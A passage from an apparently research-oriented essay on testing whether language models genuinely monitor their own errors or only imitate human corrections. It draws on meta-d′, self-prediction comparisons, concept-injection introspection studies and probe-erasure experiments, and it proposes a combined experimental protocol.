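Psychologists faced a similar problem when they asked whether animals know that they are uncertain. In the 1990s, they trained monkeys to judge whether a patch on a screen was dense or sparse, and let them skip trials. The monkeys skipped mostly when the density was close to the boundary between the two. This may have reflected doubt, but the monkeys could also have learned that medium patches rarely earn a reward and treated skipping as the correct response to them, which would require no estimate of their own accuracy.

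Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001) removed any on-screen cue to how hard a memory test would be. A monkey saw a picture, waited in front of a blank screen, and then chose whether to take the test or skip it for a less attractive reward. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take, and they skipped more often when Hampton had shown no picture at all. Kiani and Shadlen similarly offered their sure bet only after the dots had gone.

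Kornell, Son and Terrace used a transfer test. Monkeys learned to bet on their answers in visual tasks, then bet sensibly in a new memory task, where a rule about particular stimuli would not have helped them. According to Singh and colleagues, sceptics still kept finding simpler explanations, and the debate advanced only when researchers added brain recordings.

For a language model, the equivalent of the medium patch is a question that looks hard. Human writing about obscure opera singers probably contains more doubt than writing about capital cities, so a model could learn to express doubt based on the topic.

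### Testing whether a signal tracks errors

A test can reduce the influence of such cues by looking only at wrong answers and predicting which ones the model will catch. Kumaran and colleagues found that log-probability confidence predicted Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.668 across all answers, but no better than chance among the wrong ones. The overall result probably came largely from right answers being both more probable and more often endorsed.

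If the model monitors its errors, a signal at the end of the answer should predict which errors it catches, as the post-answer probe did. If it only imitates, its objections should be unrelated to any evaluation of the answer. An imitator could still pass this test by objecting more on certain topics. Researchers can prevent this by giving the model several wrong answers to the same question, which keeps the topic constant. They also need to include right answers, because a signal can predict a model's verdicts perfectly even when the verdicts are poor.

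Counting attempted corrections separately from successful ones also helps distinguish error monitoring from imitation. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and writes "wait" after 30 of the 100, chosen at random. On average, it will reconsider 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A model that monitors its errors should reconsider mostly wrong answers, and its revisions should raise accuracy. Training an imitator on more examples of correction should produce more attempts but no higher rate of success, which is what happened in the experiments on maths and on steered responses.

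An imitator can pass this test too, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes helps regardless of what prompted it. The right comparison is therefore a model made to reconsider the same number of randomly chosen answers. A failed correction also doesn't prove that there was no monitoring, since a model can recognise an error without knowing the right answer.

Researchers could test whether error monitoring transfers to new kinds of error by inventing a calendar, explaining its rules in the prompt and asking which of two dates comes first. The training text cannot contain people correcting mistakes about this calendar. A model with a general ability to check answers should still catch some of its errors, while a model that has only learned where corrections usually occur should write "wait" in the wrong places or not at all. However, a new error may still look familiar. If the model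 writes a date in a month that doesn't exist, it may object simply because the word looks out of place.

Finally, researchers can show the model further evidence of varying strength after it answers. For example, suppose one jar has 60% red balls and another has 60% blue. The model sees three red balls and two blue ones drawn from one jar and answers "mostly red", which has a 60% chance of being right. Each further red ball multiplies the odds that the jar is mostly red by 1.5, and each blue one divides them by 1.5.

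| Further balls | Bayesian confidence in "mostly red" |
|---|---|
| Two more red than blue | 77% |
| One more blue than red | 50% |
| Two more blue than red | 40% |
| Four more blue than red | 23% |

If a model is monitoring its errors, its confidence should rise and fall with the strength of the evidence, though not necessarily by the amounts Bayes' rule gives, since people depart from those too. If it is imitating human changes of mind, it should react in about the same way to any contrary evidence, because it is responding to the disagreement itself. Gemma's responses to advice fell between these two predictions, because they depended on the adviser's accuracy, but too weakly.

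A model could also pass by treating the jars as a textbook exercise and applying Bayes' rule in writing. Blurred images would be better evidence, since the model would have to judge for itself how strongly each image supports a choice. Researchers should also include trials in which someone else makes the first choice, to separate a model's monitoring of its own choice from updating a belief about the jars.

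### Meta-d′ and its limits

The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ measures the information lost between a choice and a confidence rating. Suppose a person watches dots that drift left or right equally often, judges each direction correctly 84% of the time, and rates their confidence in each choice as high or low. Their d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2. If an ideal observer with the same d′ gave high confidence to 59% of correct choices, it would give high confidence to 14% of wrong ones.

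If the person, whose d′ is 2, gives high confidence to 36% of their wrong choices, their confidence ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1. The person's meta-d′ is therefore 1, and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5. The next table shows this case and two others with the same accuracy.

| High confidence when correct | High confidence when wrong | Meta-d′ | Ratio to d′ |
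|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 59% | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| 59% | 3% | 3 | 1.5 |

A ratio above 1 fits the second-order account, but if a model answers immediately and then reasons before rating its confidence, the extra processing alone could produce one. The ratio also doesn't show whether the ratings draw on private information, since researchers could calculate it from one model's answers and another model's ratings. Servajean and Servajean favour the measure but note recent challenges to its main advantage, which is its presumed independence from task ability and from a general leaning towards high or low confidence.

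The calculation doesn't work for open questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that trivia has no equivalent of "left or right" from which to calculate d′. If researchers use "correct or incorrect" instead, they calculate both measures from the same table of confidence and accuracy, which forces the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1. Cacioli made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper.

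The replacement measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence rating, and I is the amount by which the rating reduces it. For the hundred trivia answers tabulated at the start, 76 right and 24 wrong, H is about 0.80 bits. Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts reduce it by 0.12 bits, or about 14%. Cacioli found that the token probabilities of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters reduced the uncertainty by 15% to 30%.

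Cacioli then had to correct the results again because the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly by failing to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. The original data had suggested that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a perfect inverse ranking (−1.00). After the correction, this relationship weakened to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Scoring errors can distort the results more than the choice of formula does, because every measure of self-monitoring depends on knowing which answers are wrong.

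### Using another model as the outside reader

Researchers can test whether a model has private information about its errors by giving a second model the same transcript and asking it to predict which answers are wrong, or which ones the first model will revise. The first model should do better than the second if it monitors its errors using private information, but not if it is only imitating error monitoring.

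Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced an influential version of this test. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second character, without writing the replies out. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new sets of questions, each model predicted itself better than the other did:

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy for GPT-4o |
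|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often (35.4%) than its old behaviour (21.7%). They suggest that a model simulates its reply and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed with long replies, such as film reviews, which they could not simulate in one pass.

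The advantage disappeared on the task most relevant to changes of mind. When the models predicted whether hints or questions like "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answers, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Ashuach and colleagues likewise found little private advantage in predicting whether a model would answer correctly.

A model may also predict itself well simply because no other model resembles it as closely. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on questions about language, including grammar. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises their finding that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report. The fairest comparison is therefore with a very similar model, such as one with the same design and training data but a different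 random starting point.

Song and colleagues also tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose each token. Four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether the temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the true setting. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of other models, and neither judgement was more accurate than chance. This test is especially hard because temperature affects only the final choice of tokens and is not an input to the network. A model could infer the setting only from having written words to which it had assigned low probability.

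The rival can sometimes be a simple classifier instead of a language model. In experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Such classifiers, given only the words of the input, did as well or better. In one case, the labels described whether a fact from training or a contradictory claim in the prompt had more influence inside the model. Classifiers given just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one set of these labels with 50% accuracy for a Llama model and 57% for Gemma. The models scored 46% and 48%, respectively.

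### Changing the author or the internal state

Researchers can also show a model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. If the model has private information about its own answers, it should distinguish right from wrong better (a higher d′) when judging them. If it has learned a habit of defending what it has said, its bias should change instead, and it would endorse more of its own answers without distinguishing right from wrong any better. The experiments on ownership mostly measured how confident models were or how often they kept an answer, so they provide better evidence of bias than of monitoring.

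A higher d′ could still be misleading if one prompt encourages more careful checking than the other. An equal d′ is also hard to interpret, because a transformer that reads its own answer under another name can recompute much of what it worked out before. Changing the name therefore does not necessarily remove its private information.

Tests are more informative when they keep the text fixed and change the model's internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the experiment while adding a "bread" direction to the activations before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having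 said it. Adding a direction for a different word did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" direction after the reply.

This comes close to a test of error monitoring, because the model's judgement of its own output depended on an earlier state that was not visible in the text. But the model was judging whether it had meant to say a word, not whether an answer was correct. The added direction may also have made "bread" seem relevant to the conversation, without the model using any record of its intentions.

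The reverse test keeps the state and changes the text. Researchers could take the post-answer state from a run in which the model wrote "Sydney" and paste it into a run in which the text reads "Canberra". If the model then rejects "Canberra", its judgment depends more on the state than on the visible answer. An imitator that reacts only to the text should accept "Canberra". The test can mislead if the pasted state carries the word "Sydney", because the model might then react to the mismatch between the two cities without having evaluated either answer.

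McKenzie and colleagues showed that off-topic text alone can trigger a correction. They also measured how relevant Llama's responses were after a correction, while the steering continued. The responses scored 8.7 for relevance when Llama started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage that the researchers supplied, and 54.5 after its own correction. Ordinary on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from an internal process that resists the steering, or from the correction being more helpful text than the supplied passage.

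*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) includes a similar test in its definition of a model's sense of its own workings. The model's report must change when its internal state changes, even if the visible text does not. Geiping trained models to report facts such as which of 256 subnetworks had been most active for a particular word, and they learned to do this without losing other abilities. Models can therefore acquire some access to their internal states through training, though reporting which subnetwork was active is very different from detecting that an answer is wrong.

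### Detecting planted states

Lindsey's best-known experiment tested whether Claude models could detect a change in their own activations. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. On some trials, Lindsey added a direction for a concept, such as "dust", to the activations. A response counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

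Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best settings. Production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a simple push towards agreement. But without an explanation of the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed anything specific.

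False alarms are essential for interpreting such results, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) demonstrates with Gemma 3 27B:

| Version of Gemma | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After chat training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After chat training, with a direction for refusing requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

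Before chat training, Gemma reported injected thoughts equally often whether or not there were any. It was imitating, and a researcher who looked only at hits would have ranked it above the chat model. (These hits did not require the model to name the concept. By the stricter standard, the two chat versions scored 4.6% and 24.1%.)

The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to depend on the type of training. In another model, OLMo, it appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Training OLMo to copy only the better replies made it report an injected thought less often when there was one than when there was none. None of this training targeted injected thoughts, so OLMo probably didn't learn to detect them by directly copying the examples.

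*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also traces part of the mechanism. Some features respond to many kinds of injection and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Gemma lacked this circuit before chat training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters only while it processed the first turn of the conversation. The model's token probabilities in the next turn still showed signs of detection.

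What these models detect is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify the injected concept. Singh and colleagues added trials that used the prompt instead of an injection to push the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these prompted concepts as injected thoughts. When the researchers let them choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

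This suggests a general alarm for unusual states. It could help with error monitoring if wrong answers also produced unusual states, but many wrong answers are fluent and ordinary. For example, "Sydney" is probably a less unusual answer than "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) finds that components involved in detecting anomalies also help trained models report signals that arise naturally. This may link anomaly detection to error monitoring, but researchers would still need to show that those signals include the model's own errors.

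### Removing or transplanting the signal

Erasing the signal, or replacing it with the signal from another answer, tests whether it causes revisions. If the model relies on the signal, erasing it should make the model worse at revising wrong answers while leaving right ones alone, but its first answers should stay as accurate as before. Neither intervention should affect this selectivity if the model is only imitating. Experiments on Gemma's post-answer state found some of the effects expected if the model relies on the signal, though the state's role was partly redundant.

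An intervention can also change how often a model writes "wait" without involving an error signal. It may act directly on the words, or disrupt the model generally, as random noise did in Ward and colleagues' experiments. McKenzie and colleagues switched off their 26 features on 20 new prompts from other subjects, and successful restarts fell by 30% to 45%, which shows that the features matter beyond the prompts used to find them. But the steering always pushed responses off topic, so the experiment could not show whether the features distinguish good responses from bad ones.

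### A combined protocol

Researchers have run most of these tests separately, but one experiment could combine several. It would give a model with accessible activations 4,000 two-option questions, such as which of two cities is larger. If the model got 75% right without reasoning, there would be 1,000 wrong answers. After each answer, the model would be allowed to stop or switch to the other option. Researchers would record its activations as it writes, so they wouldn't have to paste answers back into a different prompt.

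Suppose a model answers 4,000 two-option questions, gets 3,000 right, and then switches on 30% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. The resulting 300 corrections and 90 new errors raise its accuracy from 75% to about 80%. The same number of switches made at random would have lowered accuracy to about 70%. The d′ of the model's switches is z(0.30) − z(0.03), or 1.36. With two options, switching away from a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the gain can't come from a better second attempt at finding an answer.

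The researchers then train a probe on half of the questions. On the other half, the probe should distinguish right from wrong answers to equally difficult questions and predict which wrong answers the model will abandon. A closely related model receives the same training examples but sees only the questions and answers. If this second model predicts the errors as well as the probe does, the first model's signal adds nothing to what an outside reader could infer from the text.

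Next, the researchers erase the probe's direction at the last token of the answer and at the post-answer position, because either one may be able to substitute for the other. As a control, they erase random directions of the same size. Two results that both reduce the number of corrections would mean very different things:

| | Switches on wrong answers | Switches on right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
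| Before erasing | 30% | 3% | 1.36 |
| After erasing, possible result A | 10% | 8% | 0.12 |
| After erasing, possible result B | 15% | 1% | 1.29 |

In result A, the model has lost most of its ability to tell which answers need changing. In result B, it is less willing to switch but almost as selective as before, so the direction mainly controls willingness to switch. A researcher who counted only corrections would see a smaller effect in B and might mistake it for a weaker version of A.

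The last step repeats the whole procedure with dates in the invented calendar, using the probe from the city questions without retraining it. The main combinations of results would support different conclusions:

| Signal tracks errors | Better than the related model | Erasing it lowers d′ | Works for the calendar | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No evidence of monitoring; imitation is the simplest explanation |
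| Yes | No | No | Yes or no | The model contains information about its errors but may not use it |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Monitoring of familiar kinds of error |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | General monitoring that an outside reader could match |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | General monitoring with private information |

The first row would need the most caution because a linear probe can miss a signal that the model stores in a more complicated form. If the model still changed 30% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones on equally difficult questions, something must be distinguishing the two, and the researchers would have to look for it elsewhere in the network.
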